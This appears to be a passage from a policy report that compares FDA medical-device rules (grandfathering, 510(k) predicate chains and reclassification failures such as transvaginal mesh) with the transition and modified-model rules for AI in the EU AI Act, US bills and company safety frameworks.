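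Those points are persuasive for a retailer that adapts someone else's model to answer customers' questions. But the guidelines have since dealt with most such cases, because a company that modifies a model using no more than a third of its original training compute doesn't become a provider. The points are much weaker for the original developer, which could use a blanket exemption to release increasingly capable versions of an early-2025 model, much as device makers did with old Class III types. In Europe, at least, the exemption would end in 2027.

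The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the date for older general-purpose models but postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which are applications in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, or safety parts in regulated products. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays with technical standards and national authorities. The European Parliament timeline shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for these systems only in October 2026.

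The Act permanently exempts high-risk systems sold before their start date from its high-risk duties, unless the design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under Recital 39, the date of the first unit determines whether a design is exempt. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its CV-screening software in November 2027, it can still sell the same design to private employers in 2035 without meeting the high-risk duties.

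The amendment's later start date also enlarged the permanent exemption, because any stand-alone system that first goes on sale in the extra 16 months can qualify. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer, or to describe them as minor. It suits physical products, where a factory may have thousands of identical units in stock. Software has no stock to throw away, so there is less reason to let a company keep selling new copies of an old design.

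For generative AI, the amendment gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 another four months, until 2 December, to mark their output as artificial. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission had proposed six months and Parliament three. The law firm also describes a more important dispute over when the high-risk rules would start. The Commission wanted the start to depend on its later decision that the standards were ready, with fixed dates only as a backstop. Parliament and the member states' governments rejected that and wrote firm dates into the law. The Commission's version limited the delay, which the 1976 device law did not, but within that limit the start would still have depended on the regulator's readiness.

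### Older models under the state laws

California, New York and Illinois set no deadline for bringing old models up to the new standard. A model released before a state's law took effect needs a transparency report only if its developer substantially modifies it, but the developer must still report incidents involving it.

California's exemption probably covers few models, because Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that only seven models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would exist when the law took effect. They forecast 24 by the start of the New York and Illinois laws, but developers that released new frontier models in California during 2026 already had to publish reports there, so the public loses little information from the later start in the other two states.

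The duty to report incidents falls on the developer, so the states avoid much of the trouble the FDA had with old devices. Nobody has to decide whether an incident involving a 2024 model counts as old or new. But an incident report comes after something has gone wrong, and the public may never get a basic description of an old model that people still use.

### Models whose weights are already public

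Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model to meet a deadline. In 2024 Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model, which is above the European threshold. Meta can write the missing documents and assess the model's risks by August 2027, but it can't add safeguards to copies on other people's computers or stop anyone from removing the existing ones.

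The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Under Recital 12, providers should take corrective measures if users get around a system's safeguards, but only measures that are reasonable given how they distributed the system, such as through an open-source release.

A temporary exemption has a permanent effect if a developer publishes a model's weights before the duties begin. A law can still regulate companies that host the model for others or build products on it. This might protect ordinary customers, but it would do little against someone who runs a private copy to help make a weapon. If lawmakers consider that danger serious, they should keep any transition period as short as possible for models whose developers plan to publish the weights.

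### Three ways to write the exemption

| Design | Example | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | High-risk AI systems that were on sale in Europe before their start date, with an unchanged design | The product stays exempt | Makers have a reason to keep old designs |
| Exemption until the regulator acts | Class III devices of types sold in the US before 1976 | The product stays exempt | A busy regulator can delay for decades |
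| Exemption that ends on a fixed date unless renewed | Older general-purpose models and old device certificates in Europe | The heavier duties begin | Lawmakers may extend the date if reviewers aren't ready |

A permanent exemption does little harm if the old products soon go out of use, so it is tolerable for a hosted model that its developer will retire within a year or two, especially if the developer must still report incidents. It works poorly for long-lived products, and worst for published model weights.

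One advantage of waiting for the regulator is that officials can study each product before deciding what it needs. The FDA has moved many devices to lower classes, which shows the value of such study. But the regulator could do the same study under a deadline, with the heavier duties starting automatically if it hasn't decided in time. This would give both the regulator and companies hoping for lighter treatment a reason to finish.

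A fixed date is the best default for AI models, and it should be easier to keep than it was for European devices. A regulator would have to deal with dozens of older models rather than 21,000 certificates. Customers can also usually switch to a newer model, so withdrawing an old one rarely endangers anyone as a shortage of heart valves would. The main exception is a business that has tested and certified its own product around a particular model and would need time to repeat that work.

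The European device rules suggest how to make the exemption's end date credible. Riskier products can have earlier deadlines, and the law can require companies that want the full transition period to file their documents well before it ends. Any extension should cover a named model for a stated reason, because extending the deadline for a whole category also rewards companies that made no effort to comply. The exemption should also end when the developer makes a major change to the model, so the law has to define a major change.

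## Clearing a new version by comparison with an old one

A law that regulates old products lightly until they change has to define which changes matter. The FDA makes a similar judgment thousands of times a year in 510(k) clearance, when it decides whether a new device is close enough to an older one to be sold without independent proof of safety. AI companies and regulators have begun to use similar comparisons to decide how much testing a new model needs. Device makers' experience shows how these comparisons can go wrong, particularly when each new product becomes the standard for the next.

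### The steps of a 510(k) decision

Congress wrote the test for substantial equivalence into law in 1990. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, the older device the maker chooses for comparison. It must also have the same technology, or the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as a device already on the market and that the differences in technology don't raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness". FDA's guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014) breaks the test into a series of decisions.

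The maker first chooses a predicate. It can pick a device on sale before 28 May 1976 that doesn't need premarket approval (PMA), a type the FDA has moved down from Class III, or a device that itself came through 510(k). It may also cite several predicates with the same intended use. A new dialysis catheter, for example, might combine the tip of one older catheter with the external part of another. The 2014 guidance rules out "split" predicates, where a maker takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different use.

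FDA reviewers then compare intended uses, working mainly from the label that the maker proposes. A new disease or patient group doesn't always count as a new use. For example, a surgical tool for destroying heart tissue can be the predicate for another tool with that general purpose. But to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, surgeons must create a complicated pattern of scars, which carries extra risks. The FDA would want a clinical study of whether patients get better, so it treats this as a new intended use and requires PMA if the maker wants to sell the tool for it. Only about 10% of the FDA's refusals are for a new intended use.

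Next, reviewers compare materials, design, energy source and other features. Most new devices differ from their predicates in some way, so reviewers mainly have to decide whether a difference raises a new kind of safety question. In one of the FDA's examples, the predicate is a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos and the new device uses a laser. The laser's heat could damage the embryo, a risk the mechanical tool did not pose, so the devices are not equivalent. The FDA rarely refuses a device at this step.

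If the differences raise no new kind of question, the maker moves on to performance data. The Digital Medicine Society's *510k Decision Making Flowchart* shows two decisions at this stage, whether the maker's test methods are acceptable and whether the results demonstrate equivalence. By law, the FDA may request only the minimum information it needs to decide.

The FDA illustrates these steps with a knee implant. The maker wants to use a new coating and chooses a knee implant with a different coating as its predicate. The two implants have the same intended use, but their coatings differ chemically. Reviewers would ask the same questions about either coating, which are whether the body tolerates it and whether it affects how firmly the implant stays in place. The maker can therefore answer them with test data. It can also use the test methods from a hip implant that already has the new coating,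 although the hip implant can't be the predicate.

A device that fails the comparison because of its intended use or technology goes into Class III, and its maker must seek premarket approval (PMA) or, if the risk is low enough, De Novo classification. If the only problem is weak data, the maker can try again with better data.

### Why equivalence doesn't prove safety

Unlike PMA, a 510(k) submission shows only how a device compares with its predicate. If a predicate injures 4 in every 100 patients but nobody has counted the injuries, a new device that injures patients at the same rate is equivalent to it. The FDA relies partly on its earlier finding that the predicate was acceptable, but that finding may rest on a comparison with a still older device. The chain of comparisons can end at a product from before 1976 that no regulator reviewed.

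The US Supreme Court considered this kind of clearance in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr's Medtronic pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the wire that connects a pacemaker to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 as substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. Medtronic argued that federal regulation protected it from her lawsuit under state law.

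The Court let the lawsuit go ahead. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that FDA staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval review and 20 on a 510(k) review. He quoted the lower court's description of the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had never required the lead to have a particular design, so a state jury that found the design defective would not contradict a federal requirement. In 2008 the Court reached the opposite result for a device with premarket approval, because the FDA had reviewed the safety of that design.

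In a 2011 report commissioned by the FDA, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended replacing the 510(k) route. Its committee concluded that the route could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as makers only had to match an earlier device. It wanted a new system that combined evidence from before and after a device went on sale. The committee did not claim that the devices on the market were generally dangerous, and it found the available data too poor to show how much harm they caused. The FDA decided to keep the route and improve it.

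The FDA's main reply is that safety still matters in every 510(k) review. In the 2014 guidance, it explains that a maker must supply more evidence for more significant differences from the predicate. The review therefore covers more than appearance. But good tests of a difference can only show that the new device is about as safe as the old one, and can't make up for missing evidence about the old one.

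### The ancestry of a surgical robot

When a cleared device can serve as the predicate for a later device, many small differences can add up to a large one. Researchers call this predicate creep. They have traced it in metal hip implants and surgical mesh, both of which harmed patients, and in products with better safety records.

In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) examined the da Vinci Si, a robot with arms that surgeons control from a console to operate through small cuts. The FDA cleared it in February 2009. They searched the FDA's public databases for the robot's predicates, then for the predicates of those devices, and so on. The family tree had 50 devices. The oldest was a unit for freezing tissue, cleared in 1981, and the others included ultrasonic cutters, forceps, a surgical sponge and a system for positioning an endoscope.

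Lefkovich and Rothenberg compared the 50 devices by product code, because reading every technical description would have been slow and many were not public. The FDA gives the same product code to devices with the same intended use and similar technology. The 50 devices had 15 different codes, and only 17 had the robot's code. Along one branch, freezing units were predicates for devices that cut tissue with electricity or microwaves, which in turn were predicates for computer-controlled surgical systems. Surgeons operate with the robot, but its official description is still "endoscope and accessories", which suggests a tool for looking inside the body.

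Most of the big jumps came from combining features of several familiar devices. The makers generally hadn't used split predicates, so the 2014 rule against split predicates would not have prevented these jumps. Lefkovich and Rothenberg also warn that a company could get a "step" device cleared mainly to serve as the predicate for a more ambitious one.

The study shows that the technology changed a great deal, but it doesn't show that the changes made it dangerous. The da Vinci Si had 24 recalls in the FDA's middle category, Class II, and none in Class I, the most serious. A new product code may reflect an administrative decision rather than a technical change, and the robot's maker probably did tests that don't appear in the public summaries. Lefkovich and Rothenberg accept that some creep is useful, since a maker that could only copy a predicate device could never improve on it.

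The thin public evidence is harder to defend. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite a separate study of the ancestry of surgical robots, which found clinical data for only 7.3% of the clearances and no supporting data for 27.9%. They propose a public map of predicates, so that the FDA could spot the large jumps and ask for more evidence, such as a small clinical trial, without asking for more on routine improvements.

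### When the predicate has been recalled

A maker can use a recalled device as a predicate. The law excludes a device only if the FDA removed it from the market on its own initiative or a court found that it violated certain rules. Most recalls are voluntary, and many correct a product without withdrawing it, so the device can remain a valid predicate.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) examined all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44.1%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall. Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had themselves been predicates, for a total of 265 later devices.

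Kadakia and colleagues then compared devices whose predicates had Class I recalls with a matched group whose predicates did not. The devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). The 44.1% figure covers only devices that were later recalled, and the share among all new devices is much lower.

Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) reports a study with a broader sample, in which Everhart and colleagues used a computer program to extract the predicates from public documents on 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of the devices (11.4%) had a Class I or Class II recall. About 94% of all the devices had cited no predicate with an ongoing recall. For the 0.8% that cited predicates with three or more ongoing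 recalls, the chance of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher than for devices whose predicates had none. Devices with more predicates also had slightly more recalls.

Neither study proves that relying on a recalled predicate causes the next recall. Some products, such as drug pumps, are hard to make safely, and a new pump will usually cite an old one, so both may be recalled for that reason. Kadakia and colleagues' matching reduces this problem but can't remove it. Even without proof of cause, a regulator could treat a recalled predicate as a warning sign and ask the maker to show that the new design fixes the old fault.

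### The defence of 510(k), and attempts to reform it

Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on the Everhart study, told Medical Xpress that the 510(k) process "energizes innovation and competition" and that the FDA should supplement it with more guidance on risky characteristics. A company with a slightly better catheter can sell it without running a trial to prove again that catheters work. Most cleared devices are never recalled. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found recalls for 197 of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023, and only 11 had a Class I recall.

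Kramer and colleagues' review had already found more recalls among approved devices than among cleared ones. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers products from 2008 to 2017, the estimated chance of a recall within nine years was 12.6% for 510(k) devices and 32.0% for PMA devices. For Class I recalls, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%. PMA devices may be recalled more often simply because they are riskier, but their recalls show that stricter review doesn't find every fault. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation* reports that Mooghali and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 193 approved high-risk devices. Most of the features observable before sale, including those of the main clinical study, weren't significantly associated with later recalls.

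The defence is convincing for a small change to a device that people have used safely for years, but much weaker for a large change or for a predicate that nobody has studied.

The FDA has tried to steer makers towards better predicates. In 2018 it proposed to publicise devices whose predicates were more than ten years old, hoping that makers would choose newer ones. It dropped the idea after public comments. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) explains that an old implant may have decades of safety data, while software may benefit from a recent predicate with modern security features. Everhart and colleagues also found slightly fewer recalls among devices whose newest predicate was older, which gives little support to an age limit.

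The 2023 draft guidance instead recommends choosing a predicate that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods
- has performed as safely as expected in use
- has no unresolved safety problem caused by its design or the way people use it
- has had no recall because of its design

A maker that can't find such a predicate can use a flawed one and explain how its device avoids the known problems. The advice is sensible but not binding, and the FDA has been slow to finish it. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* places it on an "Under Construction List", separate from the guidance the agency planned to publish that year. Joseph Ross, a Yale professor of medicine and one of Kadakia's co-authors, told Medical Xpress (2023) that only Congress can stop makers from using recalled predicates.

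### AI-enabled devices

According to *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026), 96% of AI-enabled medical devices reached the market through the 510(k) route. The FDA authorised 18 AI-enabled devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024, while the total number of device authorisations barely changed.

Kim, a legal scholar, thinks substantial equivalence is incompatible with machine learning. Much of a catheter's behaviour can be predicted from its material and shape, but a trained model's behaviour also depends on its data. Two programs with the same purpose and structure can make different mistakes because their developers trained them on different patients' scans. Kim also cites the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer had reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking that it suited the new one. Kim suggests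 regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a new FDA centre for it.

Kim goes too far in describing 510(k) as designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing, since the FDA can require performance data, including clinical data, when a new device differs from its predicate in a way that matters. A maker of scan-reading software, for example, can test it on the same images as its predicate and compare the errors. It is less clear whether the FDA asks for enough of this evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices had been recalled, typically about 14 months after authorisation, and that only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical performance study.

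*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also found that recalls were uncommon but came early, and that most involved products without clinical validation. One remedy it suggests is a clearance that expires unless the maker supplies confirming data. That would suit AI better than a permanent clearance, because the maker could collect the data while people use the product.

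Under FDA rules, a maker that changes its own cleared device should compare it with the version in its most recent 510(k), not with the version just before the change. Small changes therefore add up until one of them requires a new submission. Once the FDA clears the changed device, however, later changes are compared with that version instead.

The other rule covers devices that a company can change without a new submission if it follows a plan agreed with the FDA in advance, which the Congressional Research Service calls a "predetermined change control plan". If another company wants to use such a device as a predicate, Congress requires it to compare its own product with the version that the FDA reviewed, before any of the planned changes, so the point of comparison stays fixed even as the device changes.

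### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule lets each version of an AI model be up to 5% riskier than the one before. If the developer uses the full allowance every time:

risk after n updates = original risk × 1.05^n

After ten updates, the risk is 1.05^10 ≈ 1.63 times the original, though no single update broke the rule. After 15 updates, it has more than doubled. A developer updating every four months would release ten updates in just over three years. If the rule instead compared every version with the original, the second update would break it, because the risk would then be 10.25% above the original.

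The rule permits this, but it won't necessarily happen. Developers also add safeguards, and a new version may be safer than the last. However, risk can rise gradually even under a rule that allows no increase, because tests can't detect small differences.

Imagine a test of 400 questions about dangerous biology on which a model answers about half correctly. If the results for two models are independent, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points:

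1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.07

A developer could therefore describe a model that scores 6 points higher as no different from the last one. After five such releases the score would be 30 points higher, though no comparison between consecutive releases would have shown a clear increase. Comparing each release with the original would show a clear increase at the second release, when the gap reached 12 points. Adding questions to the test would narrow the margin but wouldn't remove it.

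### AI rules on similar and modified models

The closest AI counterpart to 510(k) is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps companies comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter can avoid some duties, including independent external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The company makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons.

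The test has three parts. The company must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. And the company must know of no difference in the models' design, behaviour, uses or safeguards that could reasonably increase the risk. Like the 510(k) steps, the test combines a search for new kinds of danger with a comparison of test results. It is stricter than 510(k) about capability, since a more capable model generally can't qualify.

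The choice of reference model has the same weakness as the choice of predicate. A reference model must either have completed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. The company must also know enough about it and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception for older models resembles the one for devices from before 1976, because a model can become the standard for others without having had the full assessment. Models can also drift from the original reference over successive comparisons, because a model that skipped outside evaluation can apparently finish the rest of the process and become a reference itself, and the code lets companies disregard minor capability increases that don't materially raise the risk.

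The code deals better than device law with references that turn out to be unsafe. If a reference model loses its status, a company that relied on it has six months to find another suitable reference or take on the duties it had avoided. A device maker faces no such deadline when the predicate for its device has a Class I recall.

The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for companies that adapt someone else's model at a third of its original training compute, which is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of risk. Fine-tuning a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the 1.8 × 10^25 used to train the original model in the earlier example. That amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

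Several companies can also each stay below a third while together changing a model considerably. If three companies in turn add 5 × 10^24 operations each to that model, each uses 28% of the original compute and none becomes a provider, though together they have used 83%. The guidelines are stricter with the original developer. They treat everything it does after the main training run as part of the same model's life, so it can't escape its duties by giving each update a new name.

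The July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that "necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". The examples are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. They are well chosen because each can increase risk without further training by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

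The definition is partly circular, because a change counts only if it requires a risk assessment, and the developer needs to know whether the change counts before it can tell what the law requires. The definition also doesn't mention retraining. A developer that retrained a model and offered it in the same way would have to report only if the result was "new", which the bill doesn't define. The bill's rule for counting a model's compute also uses the term "substantial modification", but for additional training, which doesn't fit a definition about deployment.

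Regulations could fix much of this. The bill would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to set criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. Those criteria could require developers to add up all changes since their last report. A licensed outside organisation would also report at least every six months on whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate, whatever the developers called their updates. The organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, rather than whether it resembled the previous model.

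Company policies also contain rules about when to test again. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a new model needed a full assessment after fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of improvements. Both were measured from the last fully assessed model, so small steps added up. For example, if each of two successive models used three times as much effective compute as the one before, the second would be at nine times the last assessed level and would need a full assessment.

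OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to new frontier models and to deployment changes that mean an existing report on a model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Its examples of such changes, which include fine-tuning access and the release of weights, closely match those in the FRONTIER Act. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for another risk assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Both rules depend on the company's judgement, and neither sets a numerical limit on accumulated change.

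OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to relax them only after checking that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce the change publicly. But the company could still use a competitor's weak safeguards as the standard for its own, much as a device maker can rely on a competitor's product as a predicate.

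| Rule | What the new version is compared with | Do small changes add up? | What if the reference proves unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A predicate the maker chooses | Only until the next clearance | Usually still valid after a voluntary recall |
| EU Code of Practice | A "safe reference model" the company chooses | Not reliably, because the reference can change | Six months to find another or take on the full duties |
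| Commission's one-third test | The original model's training compute | Not across separate companies | No effect |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The way the developer deployed the model before | Left to future regulations | No rule |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | The last fully assessed model | Yes, until the next full assessment | No rule on references, but full assessments use set capability thresholds |
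| OpenAI's 2025 framework | The existing reports on the model | No stated limit | No specific rule on references |

### Comparisons that limit drift

A comparison with the last version does little harm if it only decides when to test. Anthropic's count restarted after each full assessment, but the assessment measured the model against fixed capability thresholds, so a model that had gradually become dangerous could still fail. In 510(k) clearance, the comparison decides whether the product passes, so an unsafe predicate can lead directly to an unsafe device. AI rules should use comparisons to schedule and shorten tests, and judge the results against a standard that doesn't change with each release.

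If a law lets a model skip tests because it resembles another, only a fully tested model should serve as the reference. In the 5% example, every version would have to stay within 5% of a model that had passed the full tests, however many releases came in between. A developer that wanted to exceed that limit would have to run the full tests again. This would require more testing than 510(k) does, but much less than fully evaluating every update. Models also change so quickly that an old reference soon stops being useful. A model that can run software for hours raises questions that nobody would have asked about a chatbot, so it should get a full assessment.

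Regulators also need a record of which models relied on which references, so that they know which models to re-examine when a reference proves unsafe and loses its status. Kadakia and colleagues found 104 recalled devices that had served as predicates for 265 later ones, but they had to reconstruct those links with a commercial database. An AI regulator could require each developer to name its reference model in the report it already files.

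## Finding out that a class was too low

When a regulator puts a product in too low a class, the product usually goes on sale without the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. The FDA then has to learn of the mistake from injured patients, their doctors, foreign records or lawsuits. This happened with a pelvic surgery mesh, a metal hip and a tool for cutting up tissue, all of which reached patients through 510(k) clearance.

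### Transvaginal mesh

In pelvic organ prolapse, weakened tissue lets the bladder, womb or bowel press down into the vagina. Surgeons can repair it with stitches in the patient's own tissue, or reinforce the repair with mesh. "Transvaginal" means the surgeon inserts the mesh through the vagina rather than the abdomen.

Surgical mesh was on sale before 1976, and the FDA put it in Class II. From 1992, the agency cleared mesh for prolapse under the same general classification. It had cleared more than 100 such submissions by the time its *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2014) proposed a higher class.

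Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, traced 61 devices back through their predicates to two products, Mersilene and ProteGen. Mersilene was a polyester mesh that surgeons had used for hernias since 1954. ProteGen, a sling for urinary incontinence, was cleared in 1996 with Mersilene as its predicate, although nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor (*Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*). ProteGen was off the market by 1999 because of erosion, infection, pain and abnormal openings between the urethra and vagina (*Biomaterials in urinary incontinence and treatment of their complications*), but products descended from it stayed on sale.

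In its 1999 guidance, the FDA asked mesh makers for tensile and burst strength, but not for tests of the material under repeated loads. Heneghan and colleagues found no clinical trial in the clearance records of any of the 61 devices. For the products they could match to a randomised trial, the first results came out a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after.

The most common complication specific to mesh was exposure, in which the mesh wears through the vaginal wall. A 2011 review that the FDA relied on, covering studies of 11,785 women, found exposure in 10.3% within a year. Among women with exposure of a synthetic mesh that doesn't dissolve, 56% needed an operation to cut it out, and some needed two or three more. Another review found that complications led to repeat surgery for 7.2% of women with transvaginal mesh and 1.9% of those with an ordinary repair,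 even though the mesh studies followed patients for about half as long. Mesh often restored the anatomy better, but women who had it reported no greater improvement in quality of life.

The FDA learned of the problem from injury reports, and after receiving more than 1,000 it issued a public warning in October 2008. A panel of outside experts recommended Class III in September 2011, and from January 2012 the agency ordered makers to run follow-up studies. Heneghan and colleagues examined 119 of these orders. In 79 cases the maker stopped selling the product instead, and in another 26 it changed the product's stated use. By March 2017 only seven studies were under way, and none had reported results.

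The FDA moved the mesh to Class III in January 2016, 24 years after it first cleared mesh for prolapse and seven years after its first warning. About 50 commenters on the proposal had asked for a ban, a recall or a halt to the use of all surgical mesh. The FDA replied in its final order, *Obstetrical and Gynecological Devices* (2016), that it lacked the evidence for a ban, which requires a finding of "unreasonable and substantial risk". It could move the mesh to Class III on the weaker ground that nobody had established its safety. Makers then had until July 2018 to apply for premarket approval (PMA). In April 2019 the FDA turned down the remaining applications for the mesh and ordered the companies to stop selling it.

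The devices descended from ProteGen included useful products as well as harmful ones. Later studies of products from Boston Scientific and Coloplast found that, after 36 months, women with mesh had done about as well as women without it. The FDA still considered the balance of benefit and risk unfavourable, because mesh adds the risk of exposure and the studies showed no extra benefit. The 2011 panel, however, left incontinence slings in Class II, and in 2024 the agency concluded that a newer, smaller kind worked as well as the traditional kind.

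### Metal-on-metal hips

In a metal-on-metal hip, a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. The rubbing surfaces can shed particles that damage the surrounding muscle and bone, and the patient may need a second operation to replace the implant. These hips were in Class III throughout, so their class was never too low, but the exemption for device types from before 1976 let makers use the 510(k) route.

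DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, began selling its ASR XL hip in the United States in 2005 without a clinical trial. Australia's joint registry showed a high failure rate, and DePuy withdrew the product there in December 2009. It recalled the ASR hips worldwide in August 2010, after data from the registry for England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed a replacement within five years. By then, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR hips. The United States had no national joint registry at the time.

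The FDA proposed to require premarket approval (PMA) for metal-on-metal total hips in January 2013 and issued the final order in February 2016. From May 2016, makers could not sell the hips without approval, according to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. That was 11 years after the ASR XL reached American patients and 22 years after the agency listed this type of hip among its most urgent unfinished cases.

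DePuy also made a version for hip resurfacing, in which the surgeon caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. This version used the same cup but needed PMA in the United States. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the FDA had refused to approve it in 2009 after reviewing the company's clinical data. DePuy kept selling the ASR XL to Americans because that version already had 510(k) clearance.

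### Power morcellators

A power morcellator is an electric tool with spinning blades. Surgeons used it to cut up a womb, or benign growths called fibroids, and remove the pieces through small incisions. The FDA put it in Class II and cleared the first one in 1991 through the 510(k) route, which did not require a trial that followed patients for years after surgery.

If a supposed fibroid is actually a cancer, a morcellator's blades can scatter it through the abdomen. Doctors knew of this danger but thought it very rare. In October 2013 Amy Reed, a Boston anaesthetist, had her womb removed with a morcellator and then learned that it had contained a sarcoma, an aggressive cancer. She and her husband, the surgeon Hooman Noorchashm, campaigned against the tool, and the FDA received its first reports of such harm that December.

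The agency then moved quickly. In April 2014 it estimated that about 1 in 350 women having surgery for fibroids had a hidden sarcoma, though some gynaecologists thought this too high, and it discouraged use of the tool. In November it called for a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. This came 23 years after the first clearance but less than a year after the first reports.

Morcellators are still in Class II, and the FDA never issued a formal recall, as Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) note in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*. The FDA now recommends cutting up the tissue inside a containment bag. That is the sort of special control Class II was designed for, and regulators could have required something like it without moving the device to a higher class.

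### Failures in the highest class

Essure shows that Class III doesn't prevent every such failure. It was a small metal coil that doctors placed in each fallopian tube to sterilise a woman without surgical incisions. The FDA approved it in November 2002 based on studies that had no comparison group.

Some women later reported lasting pain, heavy bleeding and coils that had pierced the tube or moved into the abdomen. Thousands compared their experiences in a Facebook group, and the FDA received most of the reports after 2013. The agency consulted a panel in 2015 and required a boxed warning in 2016, 14 years after approval. Bayer, which then owned the product, stopped selling it in the United States at the end of 2018, again without a formal recall.

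Pain and heavy bleeding are common among women who have never had the implant, so a study without a comparison group can't show how much of either the coils caused. Essure's class required clinical evidence, but the evidence wasn't enough to determine this. Weak studies were common in PMA applications. Kramer and colleagues reviewed research on heart and blood vessel devices approved between 2000 and 2007 and found that only 27% of the 123 supporting studies were randomised and about two-thirds of the applications rested on a single study.

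Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting an implanted defibrillator to the heart, was also a PMA device. It broke more often than expected, and Medtronic recalled it in October 2007, three years after approval. Dubin and colleagues trace the fault to a change the company made through a supplement to an existing approval. Even in the highest class, a modified product can reach patients with much less evidence than the original.

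| Device | Class and route | What exposed the problem | What changed | Years from first US clearance, sale or approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transvaginal mesh | Class II, 510(k) | Injury reports to the FDA | Moved to Class III in 2016 | 24 |
| ASR XL hip | Class III, but 510(k) allowed | Registries in Australia and Britain | PMA required for this type from 2016 | 11 |
| Power morcellator | Class II, 510(k) | A patient and her husband | Boxed warning in 2014, class unchanged | 23 |
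| Essure | Class III, PMA | Patients organising online | Boxed warning in 2016, class unchanged | 14 |

### Which harms a higher class would have prevented

Whether a trial before sale would have caught a problem depends mainly on how common the harm is and how soon it appears. If a share p of patients has a complication during a trial, the chance that a trial of n patients includes at least one case is:

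1 − (1 − p)^n

Mesh exposure affected about 10.3% of women within a year. A trial of only 50 women would have had a 99.6% chance of including at least one case, and would have included about five on average. A larger trial comparing mesh with ordinary repair would also have shown whether patients felt better with mesh. When the FDA finally demanded such evidence, no maker could supply enough. A higher class would therefore probably have kept much of this mesh off the market, or at least limited it to research.

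If the FDA had put all pelvic mesh in Class III in the 1990s, incontinence slings would also have needed premarket approval, and patients would have waited longer for a treatment that turned out to work. The panel avoided this in 2011 by considering each use of mesh separately, but by then it had years of evidence about each one.

For the ASR hip, the answer is less certain. Many failures came several years after surgery, so a two-year trial would have missed some. But the FDA's refusal of the resurfacing version suggests that even fairly early clinical data would have stopped or delayed the product. A registry would still have been needed to measure the full failure rate.

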